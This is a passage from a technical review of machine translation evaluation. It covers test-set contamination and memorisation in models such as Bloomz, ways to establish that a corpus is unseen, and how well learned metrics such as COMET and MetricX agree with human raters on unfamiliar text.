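This suggests that heavy memorisation of FLORES is uncommon among these models, which fits the evidence on dilution, but it doesn't rule out milder contamination. The new sentences keep the structure of the old ones, so a model that remembers the original could still benefit from it somewhat. A drop in score may also reflect harder names rather than memorisation, since the models translated sentences about the United States better than sentences about other places. To look for memorisation more directly, Chen and colleagues also counted words from the original reference that appeared in translations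 of the altered sentence, where they no longer belonged.

### The missing experiment

All these studies measure scores, but none had people rate the translations, so they can't show whether metrics become more or less accurate when a system has memorised the test. No published study appears to compare how well metrics agree with human raters for the same systems on contaminated and clean text.

Two studies come close to comparing how well metrics agree with human raters on seen and unseen text. The report on *North Small Translate* had people rate one system on WMT's 2024 and 2026 test sets, and found at least one major error in 15.8 percent of the older segments and 24.0 percent of the newer ones. It attributes the difference to the newer set being harder. Contamination could also have contributed, since the 2024 set had been public for longer, but the pools of raters differed slightly and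 the report doesn't give the agreement between metrics and raters for either set. Zainaldin and colleagues do report agreement, for one Greek text that had been translated before and one that had not, but the two texts differ in difficulty and in how much translation quality varied.

There are reasons to expect contamination to affect how well metrics agree with human raters, but the direction is hard to predict. If a system reproduces some references and translates everything else badly, quality varies widely and the correlation between metric and raters will look high. If it reproduces a reference with one wrong number, a metric that uses that reference may barely lower the score, while a rater marks a critical error. If the reference is poor, reproducing it earns a high score from BLEU and a low one from people. This last case may already have happened. Professional raters placed the 2023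 Chinese–English reference below eleven of fifteen systems, and it belongs to one of the test sets that Kocyigit and colleagues inserted into the training data. With 100 copies, their large model's BLEU on that set rose from 19.8 to 32.6, and its MetricX score improved from 5.5 to 4.3. It is unknown whether readers would have noticed any improvement.

A direct test could split one test set at random into halves. Researchers would train one model with copies of the first half in its data and an otherwise identical model with copies of the second. Both would then translate everything. Each passage would be familiar to one model and new to the other, so difficulty, subject and reference quality would be the same on both sides of the comparison. People who don't know which passages had leaked would rate all the translations, and several kinds of metric would score them. With M for a metric's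 average score, converted to the raters' scale, and H for the average human rating, the quantity of interest is

D = (M_seen − H_seen) − (M_unseen − H_unseen)

If D is positive, the metric overrates memorised translations more than new ones. The researchers would also compare agreement on single passages, allowing for any difference in how much quality varies. The metrics themselves should not have been trained on the test set.

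Two models translating 200 passages would produce 400 translations, which one rater could score in less than seven hours at a minute each. If the difference between metric and rater typically varies by 15 points from passage to passage, D would have a standard error of √(15²/200 + 15²/200), or 1.5 points. That is small enough to detect a bias of five points, but not one point. Testing whether metrics still rank whole systems correctly would require more models, with different numbers of copies.

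Training is the expensive part. The models in *Hubble* are public, and the texts inserted into their training data were assigned at random, but the models were trained on an English corpus and are not translation systems. Briefly training an existing open model on the test set would cost less, but it might exaggerate the effect, because late copies left a larger final gain than early ones in the experiment of Kocyigit and colleagues.

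## How to tell whether a corpus is unseen

Researchers who train their own models can choose what goes into the training data. Those who test a released system usually can't inspect its training data, so they have to argue from other evidence that a corpus is absent. Absence is harder to prove than a leak, because finding one copy of the test set in the data is enough to prove a leak, while proving absence requires ruling out copies in any format or language.

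### Text newer than the model

A model can't have trained on text that people wrote after its developers stopped collecting data. WMT relies on this. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers looked for the most recent text they could legally use and had professionals translate it. The news articles were from February 2025, the social media posts were from March and April, and the English fiction was an amateur story that appeared online in April. In 2026, WMT released the test documents on 18 June and required the translations by 2 July. In both years participants could train on almost any data, so the protection comes from the dates rather than from rules about training.

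The 2025 test included some old text. Its Japanese fiction consisted of two stories from 1938 and 1942, which the organisers chose partly because a digital library had only recently put them online. They give no dates for the YouTube videos used in the speech portion. A model may well have been trained on the Japanese stories, but it can't have memorised a Chinese translation that an agency made for the contest. Since training on the source alone barely raises a system's score, a new translation of an old text is still a reasonable test, provided that nobody had published an earlier translation.

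A test set's release date also guarantees that it is unseen only for systems finished before that date. WMT publishes its test sets and suggests that participants use past ones for development, so the 2025 set was unseen for the systems of 2025 but may not be for those of 2026. For this reason, Cohere tested its model in *North Small Translate* on the 2026 set, which came out after the model was finished. (The lead author also helps organise WMT, which the report discloses as a conflict of interest.) The timing shows only that Cohere's model had not seen the set. The systems it was compared with included Google Translate and DeepL, online services whose owners can update them at any time.

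New text can also expose contamination in an older test. The developers of Bloomz, an open multilingual model, documented that they fine-tuned it on FLORES-200, the version of FLORES with about 200 languages. For *Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023), experts translated 1,000 sentences of English news from August to October 2023 into Chinese. Bloomz did much worse on these than on FLORES, while each of the other models did about equally well on both. If the news had been harder to translate, the other models should have done worse on it too.

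### Private test sets

A test set can stay unseen for longer if its owners never publish it. The plant logs that Schmidt and colleagues used were private in both languages, but in many private test sets only the translations are private. FLORES-200 has a private portion, but *From LLM to NMT* (2024) points out that even the English sentences in that portion come from Wikipedia, which language models have almost certainly trained on. This matters most for translation into English, where the Wikipedia sentence is the reference.

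The researchers instead matched sentences from BBC News articles in English and 36 other languages. Both versions of each article are on the public web, so the corpus is unseen only by models trained before the articles were published.

Testing commercial models on a private test set also makes the set less private. To get a translation from a commercial model, a researcher has to send the source text to the company that runs it. If a commercial language model then judges the output against a reference, the company that runs the judge receives the reference as well. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, mention two proposed precautions: encrypting test data before sharing it, and pressing the providers of closed models to let users exclude their data from training. Outsiders cannot check whether providers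 honour such exclusions.

### Untranslated works and rare languages

If nobody has translated a work, no model can have memorised its translation. Zainaldin and colleagues chose an untranslated treatise by Galen for this reason. This criterion requires no knowledge of the training data, and it holds until someone publishes a translation.

Telling whether a corpus is unseen requires knowledge of the work's history. Scholars may have translated excerpts in articles, the author may have repeated passages from another book that has been translated, or a version may exist in a third language. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, showed that training on a translated copy of a test can raise a model's score on the English original without triggering conventional detectors. Their tests were multiple-choice, where remembering the right answer is enough.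 A German version of a Greek text wouldn't give a model the English wording, but it could settle what the difficult passages mean.

A rare language is weaker evidence that a corpus is unseen than an untranslated work is. Developers have little text in the language, which suggests they don't have the test either, but the available tests are often translations of well-known English ones. Uppadhyay and colleagues audited 51 multilingual benchmarks and counted each language in each dataset separately. Translations from English made up 56 percent of the total. In the languages with the fewest resources, only about 20 percent of the data was originally written in the language. Many languages appear in just one dataset. A researcher who picks a rare language to avoid contamination may therefore end up using FLORES, which has the same sentences in every language it covers.

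### How a leak spreads between languages

In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan and colleagues tested the effect of this overlap. They had Bloomz translate 997 FLORES sentences in every direction among 15 languages, from English and Chinese to Bambara and Kikuyu. As a control, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size with no reported training on FLORES.

They scored the output with BLEU and COMET-22. A COMET score of 0.9 looks like competent translation when BLEU is 40, but suggests the model is reproducing the reference word for word when BLEU is 80.

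Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 BLEU into eight of the languages, including Tamil, Malayalam and Odia. Llama reached 30 to 40 in only a few directions, mostly between languages with plenty of data. To check whether Bloomz was simply very good at Indian languages, Tan and colleagues tried two other test sets, PMIndia and Mann-ki-Baat. These are its BLEU scores from English:

| Test set | Into Malayalam | Into Odia | Into Tamil |
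|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES | 75.4 | 69.2 | 87.6 |
| PMIndia | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Mann-ki-Baat | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

We have no Llama scores on the two smaller sets to show how hard they are, and scores this close to zero could mean that Bloomz often failed to answer in the right language. Neither problem plausibly explains a gap of 67 points or more. Bloomz had learned the FLORES answers without learning to translate into these languages.

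The inflation depended mainly on the target language. Bloomz scored about 0 when translating into Bambara, Fon, Kikuyu, Ewe and Maori. But it reached middling scores when translating from Bambara, Fon or Kikuyu into the languages whose references it had memorised. Bloomz had never trained on Ewe or Maori, yet when translating from them it still scored above 10 into a few languages and did better than Llama. A rare source language therefore does not prevent inflated scores if the model has memorised the reference in the target language.

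The source doesn't have to match the one in the training data either. In one experiment, Llama translated the Portuguese version of each sentence into Vietnamese, and Bloomz translated the new Vietnamese into Tamil. In another, Llama paraphrased the original Vietnamese.

| Vietnamese source | BLEU against the original Vietnamese | BLEU of Bloomz's Tamil output |
|---|---|---|
| Translated from Portuguese | 30.8 | 79.4 |
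| Paraphrased | 62.6 | 62.2 |

Rewording a leaked test set doesn't make it unseen. The paraphrases shared more wording with the original but triggered less of the memorised Tamil. Bloomz still scored 20 to 60 on some altered sources in other languages that shared almost no wording with the original. Bloomz recalled very little when Llama had translated from Bambara, which Llama does so badly that hardly any of the meaning survived.

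To see whether ordinary training could produce this spread, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on FLORES until it had memorised much of the set. They used only pairs with English on one side, in 11 languages, which left 90 of the 110 possible directions untrained. BLEU rose by up to 16 points in most of the untrained directions, but it mostly fell for translations into Vietnamese and Swahili. A system can therefore be contaminated in a direction it never trained on, so the absence of Tamil–Japanese pairs from the training data doesn't show that a Tamil–Japanese test is clean.

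COMET scores fell in almost all translation directions, except into Maori and Xhosa, where they were already very low. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model recited some sentences perfectly, which raised BLEU, and translated the rest worse. If so, which version of Llama looks better depends on the metric. Nobody had people rate the translations, so it isn't certain that COMET was right, but heavy fine-tuning more likely damaged the model than improved it in 90 directions it wasn't trained on.

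### When memorising the target is enough

These results seem to conflict with the finding of Kocyigit and colleagues that inserting references alone during pre-training barely raises scores. But Kocyigit and colleagues inserted the references as loose text, unconnected to any request for translation, whereas the fine-tuned Llama was trained on each reference as the translation of a particular source sentence. Because the FLORES sentences mean the same in every language, the model can produce the same reference from a source in a new language, as long as it understands enough of the source to recognise the sentence.

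The amount of exposure also differed, since fine-tuning until the model memorises the test is far more concentrated than mixing at most 100 copies into hundreds of billions of tokens. "Target-side memorisation" thus describes what the model recalls, and doesn't imply that seeing the target text alone is enough to cause it. Neither study fine-tuned a model on the Tamil side of FLORES without any sources, which would show how much of the effect depends on the pairing.

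For someone choosing a test set, an English Wikipedia sentence that appears somewhere in the training data is a minor concern. It becomes a serious one if the model was trained on it as the translation of a sentence in another language, whichever language that was.

### Changing the names

Llama's worst back-translations often kept the names and numbers of the original, so Tan and colleagues suspected that these details helped trigger recall and replaced them in the source. In "Since then, the Brazilian has featured in 53 matches", for example, "Brazilian" became "Argentine" or 53 became 78. Bloomz lost 5 to 10 BLEU points when they replaced one name or number per sentence and 10 to 20 when they replaced all of them. They propose using such replacements to detect memorisation.

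As they ran it, the test can't do this, because they scored the new translations against the original reference. A faithful translation now says "Argentine" where the reference says "Brazilian", and must lose points. Suppose a translation matches a 20-word reference exactly except for one replaced word in the middle. That word spoils one single word, two two-word runs, three three-word runs and four four-word runs, so

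BLEU = 100 × (19/20 × 17/19 × 15/18 × 13/17)^(1/4) ≈ 86

A perfect translation of the changed text loses 14 BLEU points when scored against the old reference, while a model that reproduces that reference from memory loses none. A fall in BLEU can mean that the replacement disrupted the model's recall, but it can also mean that the model translated the changed text correctly.

The control model's score also fell, by about 5 points with one replacement and 10 with all of them. Bloomz lost somewhat more points, but it started higher. A replacement that removes 14 percent of the score takes 11 points from a model at 80 and 5 from a model at 35, so much of the difference between the two models' drops could come from their starting scores.

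A better version of the test would change the names in the reference as well as the source, then count how often the old names still appear in the output. If "Brazilian" has been changed to "Argentine" in the source and a model still writes "Brazilian", memory is the obvious explanation. Chen and colleagues similarly counted leftover words in their study of 32 models.

### Searching the training data

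When developers publish their training data, researchers can search it for test examples. Kocyigit and colleagues did this and, as a result, removed 681 of the 10,172 examples (7 percent) in WMT's 2023 test set and 900 of the 3,036 (30 percent) in FLORES. The FLORES examples paired English with three languages that the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, so most of the matches were probably on the English side, which fits the warning about Wikipedia.

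A match in the training data is the most direct proof that the text was there. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because a search for identical runs of words misses paraphrases and translations into languages that nobody thought to search for. Given the results for Bloomz, a careful search would look for the reference translation on its own, whatever source language it was paired with, and would cover every stage of training. FLORES was in Bloomz's fine-tuning data, so a search of only the pre-training data could have missed it.

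Most developers don't publish enough for such a search, and many release a model without its training data. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that only three reported any check for contamination, all using techniques designed for English benchmarks. None of the closed models' developers even disclosed which languages were in the training data.

### Statistical tests

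Without the training data, researchers can look for traces of a test set in how the model behaves. Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, used a method by Oren and colleagues that relies on the order of the examples. A published test file lists its examples in a fixed order. To a model that has never trained on the file, that order should be no more probable than any other, if the order is arbitrary to begin with. The researcher measures the probability that the model assigns to the file as published and to many shuffled copies. If k of n shuffled copies are at least as probable as the original,

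p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

If the model assigns the original file a higher probability than any of 99 shuffled copies, p is 0.01. This would be unlikely if the model hadn't trained on the file. A high p-value doesn't show that the file is unseen, because a developer who shuffled the examples before training would have removed the model's preference for the original order.

Ahuja and colleagues tested seven models for contamination with FLORES and flagged all of them, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Tan and colleagues used as their uncontaminated control. Tan and colleagues' comparison still stands, since Llama's scores, unlike Bloomz's, look like ordinary translation, but calling Llama "uncontaminated" may be too strong.

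Uppadhyay and colleagues got a very different result with another method, STAMP. They had a language model write nine paraphrases of each test item, then checked whether the tested models did better on the original than on the paraphrases. On FLORES, they flagged only 15 of 1,252 combinations of model and language, or 1.2 percent. Even if nothing had leaked, their threshold should flag about 5 percent by chance, or about 63 combinations, so the result is no evidence of contamination. It also suggests that the test is cautious and could miss mild cases, although it did flag 19 of 28 combinations on PAWS-X, an older paraphrase-recognition benchmark. They did not test Bloomz, which would have shown whether the method can detect a known leak of FLORES.

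The two results on FLORES can both be correct. The order test checks for signs that the file was in the training data, and the paraphrase test checks for signs that the model does better because of it. A model may have trained on FLORES once, among trillions of other words, and retained too little of it to affect its scores. The paraphrase test is therefore more relevant to whether a BLEU score is inflated, but calling a corpus unseen requires knowing whether it was in the training data.

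Both this paraphrase test and a third method, the Data Contamination Quiz, depend on a language model's skill in the language of the test. The quiz shows the tested model the original item and four versions with some words replaced by synonyms, and asks it to pick the original, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. For mathematics problems in Amharic, the altered versions differed from the original by only 5.8 percent, so even a model that had memorised the problems might have been unable to tell them apart. The prompt also names the dataset, which can affect the answer. When Uppadhyay and colleagues changed only that name in the prompts for 100 English problems, one model's recognition rate shifted by 23 points.

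They did not run the quiz on FLORES, but they warn that contamination may appear lower in languages with little data only because the tests are weaker there. A negative result is least informative in the languages that researchers choose in the hope of finding clean text. For a corpus in one of those languages, the text's date and translation history are better evidence than a negative test result.

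## Whether metrics agree with humans on unfamiliar text

Text that is new to translation systems is often also new to the metrics. How much accuracy a metric loses on such text depends on what it learned from the human ratings in its training data and how much of that applies to the new text.

### What learned metrics have trained on

Developers build a learned metric in two stages. They start with a language model pretrained on text in many languages: XLM-RoBERTa, which covers 100 languages, for COMET-22, and a similar model called mT5 for MetricX-24. Then they fine-tune it on human ratings, mainly from past WMT contests. Most of these are ratings of news translated between modern languages, as Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*

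A text can therefore be unfamiliar in more than one way. Both metrics had Esperanto in their pretraining data but no ratings of translations into or out of it. COMET-22 had neither pretraining data nor ratings for Fongbe, a West African language with 2.3 million speakers. Log entries from a chemical plant may be in English and German, which are well represented in the metrics' training data, and still be unlike anything WMT's raters scored.

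Fine-tuning pushes a metric towards the prediction with the smallest squared error, which is the average rating of the training examples that look alike to the model. If the model can't tell good translations from bad ones in a new kind of text, its scores will tend to bunch around an average. If it has learned to associate sentence fragments and odd abbreviations with bad translation, it may mark down a correct translation of a text that is full of them. A simple formula covers both effects. Let q be the true quality of a translation and M its metric score:

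M = a + b × q + e

Here e is the remaining error. A change in a is drift, which moves all scores up or down together without changing the ranking of systems. A fall in b is compression. It also preserves the ranking if nothing else is wrong, but it makes other errors more serious. Suppose one system is 10 points better than another, and the metric gives the worse system's style an undeserved bonus of 3 points. With b at 0.8, the better system still leads by 8 − 3 = 5 points, but with b at 0.2 it trails by 1.

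Reference-free metrics give scores in a narrow range. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), human scores spanned about 12 percent of their scale and chrF about 10 percent, but a large version of CometKiwi spanned 5.6 percent and the reference-free MetricX-24 only 3.4 percent, or 0.84 points out of 25. A narrow range is harmless if the errors are equally small, but otherwise minor fluctuations can change the ranking.

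### An early warning from biomedical text

In 2024, Zouhar and colleagues tested metrics on unfamiliar text by comparing their scores with expert MQM ratings of biomedical translations in 11 language pairs. On single passages, metrics fine-tuned on human ratings agreed with the experts less than they did on WMT's usual text, as measured by Kendall's tau. String-based metrics, and metrics like BERTScore that use a pretrained model but no ratings, tended to agree more. The fine-tuning looked responsible for the drop, because all the metrics should have done worse if biomedical translations were just harder to judge.

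Schmidt and colleagues reanalysed part of the data and found that BLEU is more reliable on some kinds of text than others, although this argument treats it and similar metrics as neutral. For English–Russian, BLEU beat a trivial baseline by nearly 20 percentage points on the biomedical text but only marginally on WMT's 2022 news. They suggest that biomedical writing is literal and formulaic, which suits a metric that counts matching words. In the Chinese–English data, so many translations had no marked errors that no metric consistently beat a rule that calls every pair a tie. Once they averaged scores over several passages, most metrics did better than chance and BLEU fell behind the neural ones. Too few passages had ratings from two people to show how well the experts agreed with each other. The 2024 result may still be right, but these data can't establish how much of the drop came from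 the metrics.

### Separating the metric's errors from the rater's

Schmidt and colleagues designed their own study, *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, to avoid these problems. They took English text from WMT's 2023 news, public documents of the European Medicines Agency, and the private plant logs. Six systems translated all three kinds of text into German, Korean and Chinese. One fixed group of raters for each language produced a total of 18,800 ESA annotations of 8,536 translations, with two or four raters per translation. The German raters were students with annotation experience, and the others were professional translators.

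All five metrics were reference-free. Three of them (xCOMET, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi) were fine-tuned on ratings, and the study usually reports their average. Remedy was trained on human preferences between pairs of translations. GEMBA was a prompt for GPT-4o, a general language model.

The metrics appeared to judge single passages from the plant logs as well as those from the news. From English into Chinese, the fine-tuned metrics agreed with a rater on 60 percent of pairs in the news and 62 percent in the logs, while Remedy agreed on 62 percent in the news and 69 percent in the logs. On German news, Remedy agreed with the raters slightly more often (58 percent) than the raters agreed with each other (55 percent).

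That last comparison suggests that the ratings were noisy. Suppose that a rater's score equals true quality plus a random error, and that the metric's errors are unrelated to the rater's. The correlations then multiply:

r(metric, rater) = r(metric, quality) × r(rater, quality)

r(rater 1, rater 2) = r(rater, quality)²

If the metric and each rater have a correlation of 0.7 with quality, the metric's correlation with one rater is 0.49. Two raters also correlate at 0.49, so the metric looks as good as a person. Averaging several raters reveals a difference, because it removes their random errors and leaves the metric's errors in place. The averages of two groups of four raters correlate at 0.79, but the metric correlates with a group's average at only 0.62. With unlimited raters, the figures would be 1 and 0.7.

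Schmidt and colleagues tested the effect of averaging ratings in the German data. Human agreement rose from 55 to 66 percent on news and from 53 to 63 percent on the medicines documents when they compared averages of two raters instead of single raters. When they compared the metrics with the average of four raters instead of one, agreement rose from 54 to 60 percent on news, but only from 50 to 53 percent on the medicines documents. Averaging had improved the ratings about equally for both kinds of text, so the smaller gain on the medicines documents points to errors in the metrics. Averaging four metrics brought no meaningful gain. The metrics apparently make many of the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

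The plant logs had only two raters per translation, so the researchers reduced the noise by averaging over several passages from the same system. On news, averaging three passages raised human agreement from 55 to 70 percent, and the metrics' agreement with the raters rose by a similar amount. On the logs, the metrics were 4 points behind human agreement on single passages. As the groups grew, human agreement approached 100 percent, while the metrics' agreement levelled off at about 80 percent.

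The results are similar for ranking whole systems. The metrics' soft pairwise accuracy was about 0.85 to 0.91 on news, close to the raters' agreement with each other. On the logs, it was 0.78 to 0.87 across the three languages (the paper's abstract gives 0.78 to 0.83), compared with 0.96 to 1.00 for the raters. Part of this gap comes from the raters agreeing more than they did on news, probably because the translations of the logs were worse. The log translations had an average human score of 65, compared with 84 for news, and 58 percent of their errors were major, compared with 27 percent for news. Larger differences in quality should have made ranking easier for the metrics too, but they did slightly worse than on news.

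### Errors that favour some systems

In German, the metrics' errors on unfamiliar text favoured some systems over others. The table shows three of the systems' scores from one of the two groups of raters and from the fine-tuned metrics. Schmidt and colleagues rescaled the scores within each kind of text, so the scores show the order of the systems but not how many points separated them.

| System | News: people | News: metrics | Medicines: people | Medicines: metrics | Plant logs: people | Plant logs: metrics |
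|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 0.77 | 1.35 | 0.41 | −1.20 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Microsoft Azure | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.40 | −1.33 |
| X-ALMA | −1.13 | −0.71 | −1.55 | 0.34 | −1.55 | −0.05 |

In German, people ranked the open-source system X-ALMA last of the three on every kind of text. The metrics also ranked it last on news, but placed it above DeepL on the medicines documents and above Azure on the logs. GEMBA ranked it last on the medicines documents, as people did, but also placed it above Azure on the logs. This bias toward X-ALMA did not appear in Korean or Chinese, and the German results come from only 1,354 translations. The bias may arise because X-ALMA's developers tuned it on signals similar to those the metrics learned from, and such signals are more plentiful for German.

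The overall level of the scores also drifted, in both directions. The fine-tuned metrics underrated translations of the logs, whereas Remedy overrated them by 0.30 to 0.48 standardised points and underrated translations of the medicines documents by 0.28 to 0.39. GEMBA's scores mostly stayed within 0.15 points of the raters' scores on every kind of text, so Schmidt and colleagues recommend a language-model judge for comparing quality across kinds of text.

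They also looked for the cause inside xCOMET, which marks errors as well as giving a score. On the logs, it flagged 80 percent of the characters that people had marked as errors, but people had marked only 23 percent of the characters it flagged. On news, the figures were 46 and 27 percent. It was flagging much of the unfamiliar text as faulty. In a plot of xCOMET's internal vectors, translations clustered more by the kind of text they came from than by their quality, which fits the explanation that unfamiliarity itself affects the metric's output. The fine-tuned metrics' drift also closely matched that of a metric whose only input is the translation, so their scores may have mainly reflected fluency.

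On WMT's own 2025 data, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found an overlap of 0.45 between people's error marks (on a scale from 0 to 1) but only 0.30 to 0.31 between people's marks and those of four language models. Marking different errors from people is therefore not in itself a sign of domain shift. The comparison between news and plant logs is informative because the raters and translation systems stayed the same, but the logs differ from the news in quality as well as subject. The logs are also private, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the study.

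### Languages without ratings

Results are mixed for languages the ratings don't cover, with the most favourable coming from Esperanto. de Gibert and de Gibert had one person per direction pick the best and worst of three systems' translations for 100 sentences from Spanish to Esperanto and 100 from Esperanto to Spanish. The table shows how often each metric ranked a pair of translations the same way as that person.

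| Metric | Spanish to Esperanto | Esperanto to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 52.2% | 66.8% |
| chrF++ | 55.8% | 67.2% |
| COMET | 59.5% | 71.1% |
| MetricX | 66.3% | 70.8% |

After two sentences with ties were removed, each direction has 98 sentences and 294 comparisons, so each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points or slightly more. MetricX's lead over BLEU for translation into Esperanto is too large to be chance, but the differences for Spanish are less clear. Each direction also had only one rater, so the 66 percent can't be compared with how often human raters agree with each other.

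The study shows that a metric can work in a language for which it has no ratings. But Esperanto is an easy case. It has over 380,000 Wikipedia articles, and about 80 percent of its vocabulary has Romance roots, so what the metrics learned from ratings of related languages may transfer well. The sentences also came from FLORES+, a public test set of ordinary prose, so neither the corpus nor the kind of text was new.

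Alastruey and colleagues at Meta cover far more languages, with human ratings in 161 language directions. They report that their reference-free metric, BLASER 3, correlates with these ratings several points better than earlier metrics do. Wider language coverage may help, since BLASER 3 accepts source text in more than 1,600 languages. But it also differs from the older metrics in other ways, and the same team built the metric and the test. The finding that metrics agree rather well with people comes from four European language pairs, where one would expect it. Alastruey and colleagues warn that COMET, MetricX and their own BLASER 3 need careful calibration and validation for more varied languages.

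Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) report worse results in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*. Hausa, with 58 million speakers, is in XLM-RoBERTa's pretraining data and Fongbe is not. Three raters per language scored 50 sentences from three systems, and the researchers compared the ranking of the systems with the metrics' rankings. They used Spearman's correlation, which depends on the difference d between each system's two ranks:

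ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Three systems can be ranked in only six orders, so a metric that ranked them at random would match the raters' order one time in six. Even a perfect correlation therefore can't be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, although the paper marks it as significant. Swapping two neighbouring systems lowers ρ from 1 to 0.5, and a random ranking reaches 0.5 or better half the time.

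The paper reports that BLEU and chrF++ have a correlation of 1.0 with human judgments for Fongbe and 0.5 for Hausa, and concludes that their reliability varies dramatically between languages. Its printed rankings don't support this. For Fongbe, people ranked Gemini first, GPT-4o second and Claude third, while BLEU and chrF++ reversed the last two, which gives a correlation of 0.5. For Hausa, BLEU also gives 0.5, and chrF++ gives −0.5. A difference of one swap among three systems is almost no evidence of how reliable a metric is, particularly when people scored the two lower Fongbe systems at 1.05 and 1.03 out of 5.

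COMET's result for Fongbe is more informative because people saw a large difference between the systems and COMET contradicted it. They scored Gemini's translations 2.20, about twice as high as the others, and chose Gemini as the best system 99 percent of the time. On 2,500 sentences, COMET ranked Gemini last of four systems. It gave the top rank to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that the researchers left out of the human evaluation because its BLEU score was so low (0.53). The reference translations were also poor, and some were corrupted or in the wrong language. But BLEU and chrF++ used the same references and still ranked Gemini first, so bad references alone don't explain COMET's ranking.

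Adjovi and colleagues attribute the failure to "embedding collapse", in which XLM-RoBERTa gives different sentences in the same language nearly identical vectors, with an average similarity above 0.99. But they also found this collapse in Hausa, where COMET at least ranked Qwen last, and they don't report the average similarity for a well-supported language measured the same way. The collapse may therefore not explain why Fongbe is different.

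### Old texts and cultural references

Classical Chinese differs from the rated text in age, grammar and subject. Quinjica and colleagues tested whether metrics detect specific errors in its English translations. They had GPT-4o-mini translate passages from a digital library of premodern Chinese texts, then introduced one error at a time, such as replacing a duke with a king. After two experts checked samples, the team kept 1,031 pairs of a translation and its faulty version, and 334 pairs in which the change was harmless. They used James Legge's nineteenth-century translations as references for the metrics that need them.

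Every metric preferred the original translation to an unrelated or scrambled one, but smaller errors were harder to detect. According to Quinjica and colleagues, no metric reliably detected a wrong tense or a wrong title. Only MetricX-24 detected when a word was given its modern meaning instead of its classical one, and only when it had the reference without the source. MetricX-24 was the best overall, especially at catching wrong pronouns, but it failed to penalise output in modern Chinese instead of English.

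The paper also reports that BLEU, chrF and GEMBA scored some translations higher when a subject or object was missing. This may be an artefact of the statistics, because the researchers converted each metric's score changes to z-scores, which normally means subtracting the metric's average change. A negative value then means that the metric deducted less than usual for an error, not that it scored the faulty version higher. The chrF figures fit this reading, since they are 2.55 for output in modern Chinese and negative for every other change, harmful or harmless.

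Comparing harmful changes with harmless ones avoids the problem. COMET's value was −0.50 for a wrong title, such as "king" for "duke", −0.45 for a wrong tense, and −0.49 for adding the Chinese characters after a name, which is harmless. COMET therefore reacted about as strongly to the harmless addition as to the errors. This is a weakness for historians, but the study has no matching test on modern Chinese, so the metrics might miss the same errors in a news report. The study also measures error detection, not agreement with people's ratings of whole translations.

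*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* studies catchphrases it calls "memes", which are 71 quotations from five Soviet film comedies, chosen by a poll of Russian speakers. Russian and English are both well covered, so the language can't be the main problem. In one film, a kindergarten director playing the wolf in a children's show introduces himself with a menacing rhyme. An unaided system translated the meaning accurately, but in prose. Given an explanation of the joke, it produced a rhyme that ended "and piglets? Oh, I know my stuff!"

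The reference-free neural metrics disagreed with the human evaluator even when they scored only the quotations, so the small number of important lines among thousands of ordinary ones does not fully explain the failure. A language-model judge that assessed each quotation separately, with an approved reference and an explanation, followed the evaluator's judgement. The paper also cites 2026 work by Marmonier and colleagues, in which reference-free metrics scored literal translations of idioms above idiomatic ones. Only one person evaluated the translations, so we don't know how far another Russian speaker would have agreed.

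### Poor agreement on a famous novel

Metrics also do badly on a text even more famous than the Soviet comedies, *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century Chinese novel that has been translated into Japanese since 1892. In *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, Wang and Di (2026) had eight language models translate 500 passages full of cultural references into Japanese. Sixteen Chinese and Japanese students and professors rated the results, with four people scoring each translation.

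When ranking the eight systems, xCOMET and two language-model judges had a Kendall's tau with the raters of between 0.21 and 0.36, and BLEU had one below 0.1. The first three ordered 17 to 19 of the 28 pairs of systems as the raters did, compared with 14 expected by chance. None of these results is clearly better than chance, because the tau of a random ranking of eight systems has a standard deviation of 0.29. The top three systems were also within 0.06 points of each other on a five-point scale, which makes their order hard to predict. The evidence from single passages is stronger because there are 500 for each system, and at that level every metric's correlation with the raters was extremely weak.

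Metrics can therefore agree poorly with people even on a text the models have seen. The novel is famous, and the translation systems and the judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had very probably trained on it in some form, although the Japanese edition used as the reference is only available as scanned images. Obscurity therefore doesn't explain the poor agreement, but domain shift might, since the novel could still be unfamiliar to xCOMET, which was trained mostly on ratings of modern news.

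Disagreement among the human raters explains some of the weakness. Professors gave the published translation an average of 4.52 for readability and students gave it 3.70, because the professors valued an older style that suits the novel and the students preferred easy modern Japanese. No metric could match both groups' scores. But the two groups mostly ranked the systems the same way, so their disagreement doesn't explain why the metrics ranked them poorly.

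### Text, language or culture

These studies give three explanations for poor agreement between metrics and humans: the kind of text is unfamiliar, the metric had little training data in the language, or the text has literary or cultural content that is hard to score in any language.

| Study | Human evidence | What it can isolate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | 8,536 translations, six systems, two or four raters each | Kind of text, with languages, systems and raters fixed | Whether lower translation quality contributes |
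| de Gibert and de Gibert | 200 sentences, three systems, one rater per direction | Lack of ratings in a language | Languages with little pretraining text |
| Adjovi and colleagues | 50 sentences, three systems and three raters per language | Nothing cleanly | Language coverage, bad references, very poor translations |
| Quinjica and colleagues | 1,365 edited pairs, checked in part by two experts | Which errors a metric misses | Whether the age of the text is the reason |
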